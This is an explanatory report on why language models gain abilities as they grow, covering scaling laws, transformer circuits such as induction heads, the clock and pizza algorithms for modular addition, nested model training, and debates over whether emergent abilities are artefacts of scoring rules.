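# How reasoning abilities arise as language models grow, and whether larger models contain the circuits of smaller ones

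## Parameters, loss, circuits and features

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on numbers called parameters, which start out random and are adjusted during training on billions or trillions of words to make the predictions better. A model's size is its number of parameters. Published models range from tens of millions of parameters to more than five hundred billion, and the larger ones do arithmetic, write programs and work through multi-step problems on which the smaller ones fail. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why size has this effect. They have also begun to compare the internal workings of models of different sizes to find out whether larger models keep the methods of smaller ones.

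### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some 50,000 entries or more. Each token becomes a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running list at each position the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

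Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. At each position, an attention head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at that position and every earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then brings over a weighted mixture of information from the stream at those positions. One set of parameters determines where the head takes information from, and a separate set determines what information it carries across. The MLP block is made of simple units called neurons, typically four for every number in the stream. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, a final table converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits are then converted into probabilities.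 One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token.

A model can grow by having more layers (depth) or a longer stream (width). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates the parameter count of the standard design, excluding the vocabulary tables, as about 12 × layers × width². This estimate fits the Pythia models well. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built this open family for research comparing models of different sizes (*Pythia*, 2023). For the largest Pythia model, the formula gives 12 × 36 × 5,120², or about 11.3 billion parameters.

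| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Parameters outside the vocabulary tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 19 million |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 302 million |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 806 million |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 2.5 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 11.3 billion |

A larger model does not always have more layers or heads. The 1.0B model has fewer layers than the 410M model and fewer heads in each layer, and is larger only because its layers are wider.

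Greater width gives the layers more room to pass information to one another, so Elhage and colleagues compare it to bandwidth. Depth allows composition, in which a later layer works on the results of an earlier one. Within wide limits, the balance between width and depth hardly affects the average quality of predictions. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model of 6 layers and width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model of 48 layers and width 1,600. Models with fewer than two layers were among the few exceptions, and the induction head, described below, suggests one reason. Two models with the same average quality could still differ a good deal on problems that need many steps in sequence.

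### Loss and the scaling law

The loss for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text.

Loss falls with size in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues described the pattern with power laws. The form in common use today comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

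L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is the sum of L0, A/N^a and B/D^b. L0 is the loss that no model can remove, because a writer could often have continued the text in several ways. A/N^a is how far above L0 the loss of even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters would be. B/D^b is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

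The original estimates were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a published figure. They traced the error to a fitting procedure that stopped too early and to rounding in the printed constants. Their values are L0 = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, with wide error bars on A and B. With these values, doubling the parameter count reduces the size penalty by about a fifth and does not change the other two terms.

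Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The older model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075, compared with 0.050 and 0.132 for Gopher. Gopher has the smaller size penalty, but its total predicted loss is higher, at 2.00 against 1.97. In practice, Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

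The formula is quite reliable within the range of the runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found errors of several percent where size and data are badly out of proportion. They attribute these errors to adding the two penalties, which implies that extra parameters help equally however much text the model sees. In their measurements, raising size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. On their own runs this cut the error of far extrapolation from 5.2% to 0.7%, though they had only three runs to check against, and on a second collection of runs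 the improvement was slight. If they are right about the interaction, the benefit of extra parameters depends on the amount of training data.

This matters when comparing two released models. A developer with a bigger budget usually spends it on both parameters and text, so the larger model has often seen more data and has nearly always used more compute. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train some small models on far more than around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that reaches a given loss with the least training compute, because a small model costs less to run afterwards. Even Chinchilla and Gopher differed in their optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) as well as in size and data.

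Pythia avoids much of this problem because all its models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. That is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so the small models are much closer to their best possible performance. The larger models also used more compute, as they must when the data is fixed. Differences between Pythia models are about as close to an effect of size alone as published families provide, but they show that effect at only one amount of data.

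The loss is also an average over all kinds of tokens. It can decline smoothly as models grow while the score on a particular task stays at zero across many model sizes and then climbs. An ability that appears this way is called emergent. To see what has changed inside the model when this happens, researchers need a finer unit of analysis than the loss.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or a quotation mark still being open. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. The more strongly the property holds, the further the activations extend in that direction.

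A stream of width 512 has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and text has many more properties worth tracking than that. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer, which write to the stream, contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models are widely thought to handle this through superposition, which means storing more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little.

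Superposition can, for example, store three features in two dimensions by representing them as arrows 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the current activation extends along its arrow. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. A neuron that passes on only positive values turns those two into zeros, leaving only the correct reading. When the first two features are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once. Most properties of text meet this condition, since few sentences are about, for instance, both tax law and beetles.

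A wider model could use its extra dimensions to store new features, or to store a narrower model's features with less overlap. Superposition also means that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so matching two models neuron by neuron is weak evidence of whether they represent the same properties.

### The induction head, a circuit in two layers

A model represents features and uses circuits to compute with them. A circuit is a set of components, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and the connections between them. It reproduces the model's behaviour on some task when the rest of the network is disabled. The best-understood example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. These transformers were small enough for the researchers to work out the algorithm from the parameters.

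The task is to continue a pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, then B is a good guess for the next token. In the text "Ada Quill opened the door. Ada", A is "Ada" and B is "Quill", assuming each word is one token.

1. In the first layer, a head attends from every position to the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the stream. The position of "Quill" now holds two pieces of information: the token here is "Quill", and the one before it was "Ada".
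2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at the final "Ada" that matches any position whose previous token was "Ada". The key at "Quill" fits, so the head puts its weight there.
3. The head copies "Quill" to the final position and raises its logit, which makes it the likely next token.

If nothing earlier matches, the weight falls on the first token of the text and the head contributes almost nothing.

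A one-layer model cannot form induction heads, because in its only layer a key depends only on the token at its own position and contains no information about the previous token. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied used a cruder kind of copying, which caused errors. For example, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also has to make "keep … in bay" more likely. Induction heads depend far less on which words tend to occur together. When the same researchers ran the two-layer model on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about English could not have helped.

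### How researchers test a circuit

A claim about what an attention head does needs a causal test. The simplest is ablation, which means setting the head's output to zero, running the model again, and measuring how much worse it does. Ablation has two known weaknesses. Later layers may never receive a zero from that head in normal use, so some of the damage can come from the unusual input rather than from losing what the head does. And if another head can do the same job, removing one of them may change very little, even though the job matters.

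Patching avoids the first weakness by using realistic values. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the standard test sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should prefer "Mary". A corrupted version has Mary giving the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on both versions, then runs the original again, but with every connection outside the proposed circuit carrying its value from the corrupted run. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit has produced that answer even though the rest of the network carries values that favor "John".

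Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's performance a circuit keeps. If the full model gives "Mary" a logit 4.0 higher than "John", and the gap is 3.4 when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, the circuit has kept 85% of the performance. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80%, searching among circuits with no more than 5% of the model's connections. They ranked the connections with a quick approximation because more exact methods need more runs as models grow.

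A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Up to a fifth of the performance may come from outside it, and as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a definitive way to show that a circuit contains every relevant part. The test can also miss parts because of the choice of corrupted sentence. Both versions of the John and Mary sentence call for a name, so the components that determine that a name should come next behave much the same in both runs, and the test will tend to miss them. A claim that two models share a circuit therefore covers only the part of the computation that the chosen pair of sentences can reveal.

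### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning here means reaching an answer through intermediate results. A model asked in which country the author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born could first identify the author, Astrid Lindgren, and then recall that she was born in Sweden. It could also give the same answer without any intermediate result if the question and its answer appeared together in its training data. A correct answer alone therefore does not show that a model reasoned.

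The model can keep the intermediate result inside a single forward pass or write it in its output. Inside a single pass, an earlier layer has to produce "Lindgren" in some internal form and a later layer has to use it, so the number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another. If the model instead writes "The author is Astrid Lindgren", those words become input for the next forward pass, which has all the layers available again. The induction head is a borderline case of reasoning inside a single pass, because its second layer uses a result from the first layer, but few people would call copying a surname reasoning.

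This report asks two questions about model size. The first is why larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot, especially when a problem takes several steps. The second is whether a larger model has everything a smaller one has, plus more. Developers usually train a larger model from new random parameters instead of growing it from a smaller one, so there is less reason to assume that it does, and each model had to learn separately whatever the two have in common.

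## Four meanings of "a larger model contains a smaller one"

"Everything the smaller model has" could mean its correct answers, its methods, the properties it represents, or the parts of its network. A larger model could keep some of these and lose others, so each needs its own definition and test. The names in the table are specific to this report.

| Sense | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
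| Behavioural containment | The larger model solves every problem that the smaller one reliably solves. | A problem that the smaller model solves again and again and the larger one fails under every fair prompt |
| Functional containment | For each algorithm the smaller model uses, the larger model uses the same algorithm on the same inputs, in whatever components. | An intermediate result that steers the smaller model's answer as the algorithm predicts, with nothing in the larger model that steers its answer in that way |
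| Feature containment | Each feature of the smaller model matches one or more features of the larger model. | A feature of the smaller model that no feature or combination of features in the larger model tracks on new text |
| Structural containment | Some part of the larger network corresponds, component by component, to the smaller network or its circuit. | A component of the smaller circuit with no counterpart in any candidate part of the larger network |

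Each claim concerns a particular pair of models and a particular set of inputs. As worded, a single exception refutes it, so researchers usually measure a share instead, such as the percentage of the smaller model's solved problems that the larger one also solves. The word "reliably" excludes lucky answers. On an exam with four options per question, a model that guesses will get about a quarter of the answers right, and there is no reason to expect a larger model to repeat those guesses.

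Showing that a feature or circuit is missing from a model is much harder than showing that the model got a sum wrong, because a search that finds no counterpart may have missed it. A negative result is good evidence only if the same method finds matches where they should exist.

### Clock and pizza

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this kind of addition with 59 in place of 12. Many of these networks got every test sum right, yet they appeared to use two different algorithms.

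The sum 1 + 3 on a 12-hour dial is enough to show both. In the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network does the following:

1. It represents each number as a point on a circle, with the cosine and sine of an angle as coordinates. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 1 is at 30 degrees, or (0.87, 0.5), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. The cosine of the total is 0.87 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the sine is 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. This is the point at 120 degrees.
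3. It compares that point with the point for each possible answer. The number 4 is at 120 degrees, so it gets the highest logit.

The pizza algorithm has the same first step but needs no multiplication:

1. The network places 1 and 3 on the circle as before.
2. It averages the two points, which gives (0.43, 0.75). This point lies inside the circle, in the direction of 60 degrees.
3. It doubles the angle. The MLP block can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The first coordinate becomes 0.43 − 0.75 = −0.32. A similar formula gives 0.61 for the second. The new point is at about 117 degrees.
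4. It compares that point with the possible answers. The nearest is again 4, at 120 degrees.

Doubling the angle gives the same result for all pairs with the same sum. On the dial, 10 + 6 also equals 4, and the average of those two points lies at 240 degrees, across the centre from the average for 1 + 3. Twice 240 is 480, which is 120 degrees after subtracting a full turn. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its average on the line that passes through these two averages and the centre, and the region around that line forms two opposite slices of the disc.

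The weak spot of the pizza algorithm is numbers that lie opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as a and b move apart, and researchers can test for this pattern. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula for about 75%. A single circle gives a weak signal when a and b are far apart, so the network used several circles with different spacings. It answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with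 three.

Zhong and colleagues tested what determines the algorithm by mixing ordinary attention weights with constant ones in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant weights learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary weights learned the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched to the clock only at a higher share of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is a single number however wide the stream is. For some mixtures, a narrow network would therefore tend to learn the clock and a wide one the pizza. Both would get every sum right, so behavioural containment would hold but functional containment would fail.

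Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They examined the values going into the MLP neurons of the published clock and pizza networks, where the two algorithms should differ. In both networks the values formed a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, with almost no difference between ordinary and constant attention. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. This is strong evidence about one stage of the computation, but it does not by itself explain why the correct logits depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers in one published network and much less in the other.

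Part of the disagreement is about how much detail "the same algorithm" should include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at a regular spacing, about four apart in one group, and the overlap between groups picks out the answer. At that level of detail, clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. A more detailed description could distinguish even two pizza networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the MLP block's output for every input, which doesn't show how the block does the doubling.

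Anyone claiming functional containment therefore has to state the level of description. However the dispute is resolved, matching answers do not establish a shared algorithm, because a network that had memorised all 3,481 sums would give the same answers as a network using the clock or pizza algorithm, without using either algorithm itself.

### Why a copy inside the network is not enough

Structural containment is too easy to satisfy if a matching part only has to exist. We can copy a small transformer's parameters into one with more heads and neurons in each layer, and set the outgoing weights of every new head and neuron to zero so that they add nothing to the residual stream. The larger network then gives exactly the small network's output on every input.

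Engineers call this function-preserving growth and use it to save training time, since the zero weights can still change when training resumes. The best-known version, Net2Net (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), widens a layer by duplicating neurons and dividing their outgoing weights among the copies, which also leaves the output unchanged.

So for any small network, some setting of a larger network's parameters reproduces it. Ordinary training from a random start may not reach such a setting, and even a network grown this way may lose the copy once further training alters the copied parameters. Someone could also place the small network beside a finished larger model and set all the small network's outgoing weights to zero. The combined network would then contain every component of the small one without using any of them.

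Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a large enough network with random, untrained weights very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given small network. Finding it requires only deleting connections, not training. Researchers call such results strong lottery-ticket theorems, after an earlier hypothesis in which the subnetwork, the "winning ticket", still needs training.

The main idea of the later proofs is simple. Suppose the small network has a weight of 0.37. The random network offers, say, 20 random numbers in its place, and deleting connections leaves the sum of whichever numbers remain. Twenty numbers have more than a million subsets, and one of those subsets will almost certainly add up to something very close to 0.37. Each extra number doubles the count of subsets, so the error falls exponentially. Pensia and colleagues used this argument, also in 2020, to show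 that the random network can be surprisingly small. For a target with l layers of width d and an allowed error of e, a random network with 2l layers and a width proportional to d × log(dl/e) is enough. (The theorem concerns plain networks of neurons with bounded weights, and the constant of proportionality depends on how small a chance of failure one accepts.)

If containing an ability only requires that a suitable subnetwork exist, a large enough random network can add before it is trained. But it also contains subnetworks that get every sum wrong, so all the knowledge of addition comes from the choice of which connections to delete.

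The trained model therefore has to use the contained part on the inputs in question. When the whole model runs, the part's intermediate results should vary across inputs as they do in the smaller model, and corrupting them should change the answer as it does there. The subnetwork of a random network fails this test because the random network as a whole does not add.

Trained networks can also have parts they barely use. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had three further circles among its number representations, which had little influence on its predictions and on their own gave the right answer to only 16.7% of sums. A researcher who looked only for circles would have counted these along with the three that the network used. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles formed early in training to compensate for weak spots and later fell out of use.

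### Networks trained to be nested

Some developers build in structural containment so that a single training run yields models of several sizes. *MatFormer* (Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2023) does this with the MLP blocks. The smallest of its four models uses the first eighth of the neurons in each block, and the others use the first quarter, the first half and all of them. Each training step picks one of the four sizes at random and updates only the parameters that size uses. After training, deleting the later neurons still leaves a working model.

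Devvrit and colleagues reported that every size cut from their 850-million-parameter language model had a lower loss than a separately trained model of that size. The comparison favored the cut models. According to Jin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShellElastic*, the separately trained models in this type of comparison have to share the training steps of one nested run. When Jin and colleagues gave each separate model a full run of its own, the separate models had the lower loss. The table shows the loss of the largest model in each family of five. ShellElastic is Jin and colleagues' own nested design.

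| Sizes in the family | Trained separately | MatFormer | ShellElastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119M to 285M | 3.191 | 3.314 | 3.240 |
| 375M to 906M | 2.870 | 2.963 | 2.925 |
| 675M to 1.69B | 2.767 | 2.838 | 2.796 |

Part of MatFormer's deficit probably comes from missed updates, because the neurons that only the largest model uses are updated in one step out of five on average. ShellElastic updates every parameter at every step, but at all three scales its largest model still did slightly worse than the next size down trained separately. However, the separate models took five times as many training steps in total.

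This drawback can be smaller. In Godey and Artzi's *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026), each smaller model's output becomes part of the input to the next larger one, and the smaller models also learn to imitate the largest one's predictions. Their models of 500 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters scored on average within half a percentage point of separately trained models and used 36% less training compute.

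None of this is evidence that ordinary training produces nesting. Nested training rewards the first eighth of the neurons for predicting text by themselves, but ordinary training has no such reward, so a group of neurons can depend on all the others. Godey and Artzi found that their two larger models picked the same next token more often than a separately trained pair of the same sizes, which they attribute to the shared weights and the imitation.

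Devvrit and colleagues found a larger difference with image models. They encoded a photo collection with a large model and then searched it using a smaller model to encode the queries. This worked well when the smaller model was extracted from the larger one, but accuracy was close to zero when the smaller model was trained separately. The near-zero accuracy rules out shared coordinates but not feature containment. Two networks can represent the same features along different directions, and distances between their raw activations are then meaningless.

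Two models can also share parameters without sharing a computation. When MatFormer's extra neurons switch on, they change the residual stream, so the later layers work on different values from those in the small model. ShellElastic prevents this by blocking any flow from the stream's outer dimensions to its inner ones. The small model's activations then appear unchanged inside the larger model on every input, which is about as strong as structural containment can get. Even so, Jin and colleagues found that on 71% of tokens, at least one of the smaller models gave the correct token a higher probability than the largest did. Each size converts its activations into predictions with its own final table, and the largest model's table also draws on the outer dimensions. Giving one token a higher probability is a much smaller achievement than solving a problem that the larger model fails, but the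 result shows that a larger model can contain an intact copy of the smaller computation without preserving its output.

### Which sense implies which

Structural containment implies functional containment if the matching part of the larger model is active and receives the same information as the original, because the same components with the same connections and inputs carry out the same algorithm. This holds only for the matched circuit. If the rest of the smaller model has no counterpart in the larger one, the larger model may lack the smaller one's other algorithms.

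Functional containment implies behavioural containment if the larger model carries out the algorithm at least as accurately as the smaller one and the algorithm's result determines the answer. ShellElastic shows how the second condition can fail, since other parts of the network can shift the prediction.

Functional containment also implies part of feature containment, because a model that uses an algorithm must represent the intermediate results the algorithm needs. The larger model may still lack features of the smaller one that play no role in any shared algorithm.

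The implications do not run backwards:

- **Same answers, different algorithm or features.** The network that memorised all 3,481 sums matches a pizza network on every answer. It has no need of circles.
- **Same features, different algorithm.** The clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circle of numbers and do different things with it.
- **Same features, different answers.** A model can represent a property and make no use of it when it answers, as with the pizza network's idle circles.
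- **Same algorithm, different structure.** One network could average and double within a single layer, while another spreads the two steps over several layers and more neurons.

Behavioural tests are therefore better at refuting containment than at confirming it. If a larger model really fails a problem that the smaller one solves, either it lacks a working version of the smaller model's method or something overrides that method's result. But a larger model that solves every problem the smaller one does may still use different methods, and only evidence from inside the model can show whether it does.

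### Having an ability and showing it

A wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A model's output also depends on its prompt, the text it is given, and two models may need different prompts for the same task. Suppose a small model is given "10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock =" and continues with "1". A larger model might continue with a discussion of time zones, because such discussions often follow lines like this on the web. The larger model would then fail a test that checks only the next token, but it might get every sum right if the prompt included two solved examples before the question.

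A model shows an ability under a given prompt if it reliably solves the task with that prompt. It has the ability if at least one prompt gets it to solve the task reliably without supplying the solution. This condition is needed because almost any model can "solve" a task when the answer is in the prompt. Further training on the task raises a similar problem, because it may teach the ability instead of revealing it.

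Reliable success on new problems therefore shows that a model has the ability, while failure under one prompt shows only that this prompt did not bring it out. To refute behavioural containment, a researcher has to test the larger model with several wordings, some worked examples and room to write out intermediate steps. The smaller model should get the same range of prompts, because otherwise the comparison measures the effort put into prompting each model. Containment is mainly about which abilities a model has, although a company choosing a model for a product with a fixed prompt may care only about the abilities it shows under that prompt.

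### The right baseline

Even a careful comparison will find problems that only the smaller model solves, and the difference in size may not be the reason. A number called the seed determines a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training text. Two models of the same size that differ only in their seeds will disagree on some problems, and how much they disagree depends on the task. Zhong and colleagues also found that networks can arrive at different solutions when only the seed changes.

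The natural baseline for a small model is therefore a second small model trained on the same data with a different seed. Suppose the first small model reliably solves 100 problems and a larger model fails 8 of them. If the second small model fails 15 of the same 100, the larger model's 8 failures are no reason to think that growth destroys abilities. If the second small model fails only 2, growth probably has destroyed some. One pair of small models is weak evidence, since the number of failures will vary from seed to seed.

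Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ShellElastic by calculating how far the loss would fall if one could always pick, for each token, the model that predicted it best. Choosing among the five sizes inside one network would lower the loss by 0.19, and choosing between the largest models of two networks trained separately with the same settings would lower it by 0.23. By this measure, predictions differed more between two separately trained models of the same size than across all five sizes within one nested network.

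The baseline also applies to features inside the network. Suppose 70% of a small model's features have a match in a larger model, but only 65% have a match in a second small model. The 30% without a match in the larger model would then be little reason to think that features are lost with scale.

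## Sudden and gradual gains in ability as models grow

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They add that people could not have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Arithmetic is one example. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it, while the model with 13 billion parameters scored well above zero. Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, had already reported a large jump in arithmetic between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.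 The larger model answered two-digit sums reliably and three-digit sums most of the time.

Another example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the LaMDA family, this did better than an ordinary prompt on mathematical word problems only once models reached 68 billion parameters.

These thresholds were measured on particular models from 2020 to 2022, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data can lower them. They offered only a few possible explanations for the sudden gains. A problem with many sequential steps might need a correspondingly deep network, and factual questions might need enough parameters to store the facts. They also suspected that scoring made gains look more sudden, because many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell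 as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general argument. Suppose a test counts a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

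| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct. Raising the per-token accuracy, p, from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of errors per answer from five to two, but raises the score only from 0.1% to 11%. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many errors and adds 49 points. Since p equals e^(−loss), the score equals e^(−10 × loss). If the loss declines along a smooth power law, the score therefore stays near zero for a long time and then climbs.

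A short test makes the climb look even more abrupt. At p = 0.5 the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In a long sum, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely correct than p^10 predicts, so the jump should be milder.

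Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models that the public could query at the time, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Exact-match scores fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

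Outside arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. More than 92% of those in BIG-Bench had appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps deliberately. In a family of small image networks, reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

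### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

A score can therefore jump even when the model's ability grows gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that this explains every jump, and the 92% is weaker evidence than it may seem. It shows only which metrics were in use when researchers noticed jumps, and some of those abilities might have jumped under a smoother metric as well.

Smooth metrics can also mislead, because they can improve even when a model hasn't learned any answers. On an exam with four options per question, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it knows no more than the first. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a similar pattern on MMLU and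 on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. The Brier scores of their weaker models improved during training but were still no better than the 0.75 that a model can get without reading the question. Scores became better than 0.75 at about the point where accuracy rose above 25% and the probability of the correct option began to rise.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used a probability-based metric. So on some tasks the underlying probability itself changes sharply. One possible reason is that a task needs several separate skills, or quanta, each of which a model learns completely or not at all.

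For other tasks, only the whole answer matters, as when one wrong symbol may keep a program from running. A smooth curve would still be useful if researchers could convert it into an exact-match score, but *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example where this fails. On a BIG-Bench task of unscrambling words, token edit distance correlated little with exact match and hardly distinguished hard questions from easy ones. A wrong guess can share most of its tokens with the right word without being any closer to a solution.

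### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues think that an ability depends on the model's loss, and that size matters because it lowers the loss. They therefore favor plotting ability against loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokens and the same design. The three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested saved copies of these three about every 43 billion tokens, using 12 datasets.

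When scores were plotted against loss, the points for models of all sizes fell on the same curve. A small model late in training scored about as well as a large one early in training if their losses were equal. On eight of the datasets, including reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and improved from there. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to guessing on the same four datasets.

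A loss threshold implies a size threshold, but one that moves with the amount of data. Du and colleagues derive it from a scaling law in which the data is fixed. The same step works with the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. A model gets below a loss of T once

N > (A / (T − L0 − B/D^b))^(1/a)

The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues can illustrate this, although their losses are not comparable with Du's, which were measured on different text. To reach a loss of T = 2.2, a model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 2.8 billion parameters, and one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 1.6 billion. With fewer than about 16 billion tokens, the data penalty alone keeps the loss above 2.2 at any model size.

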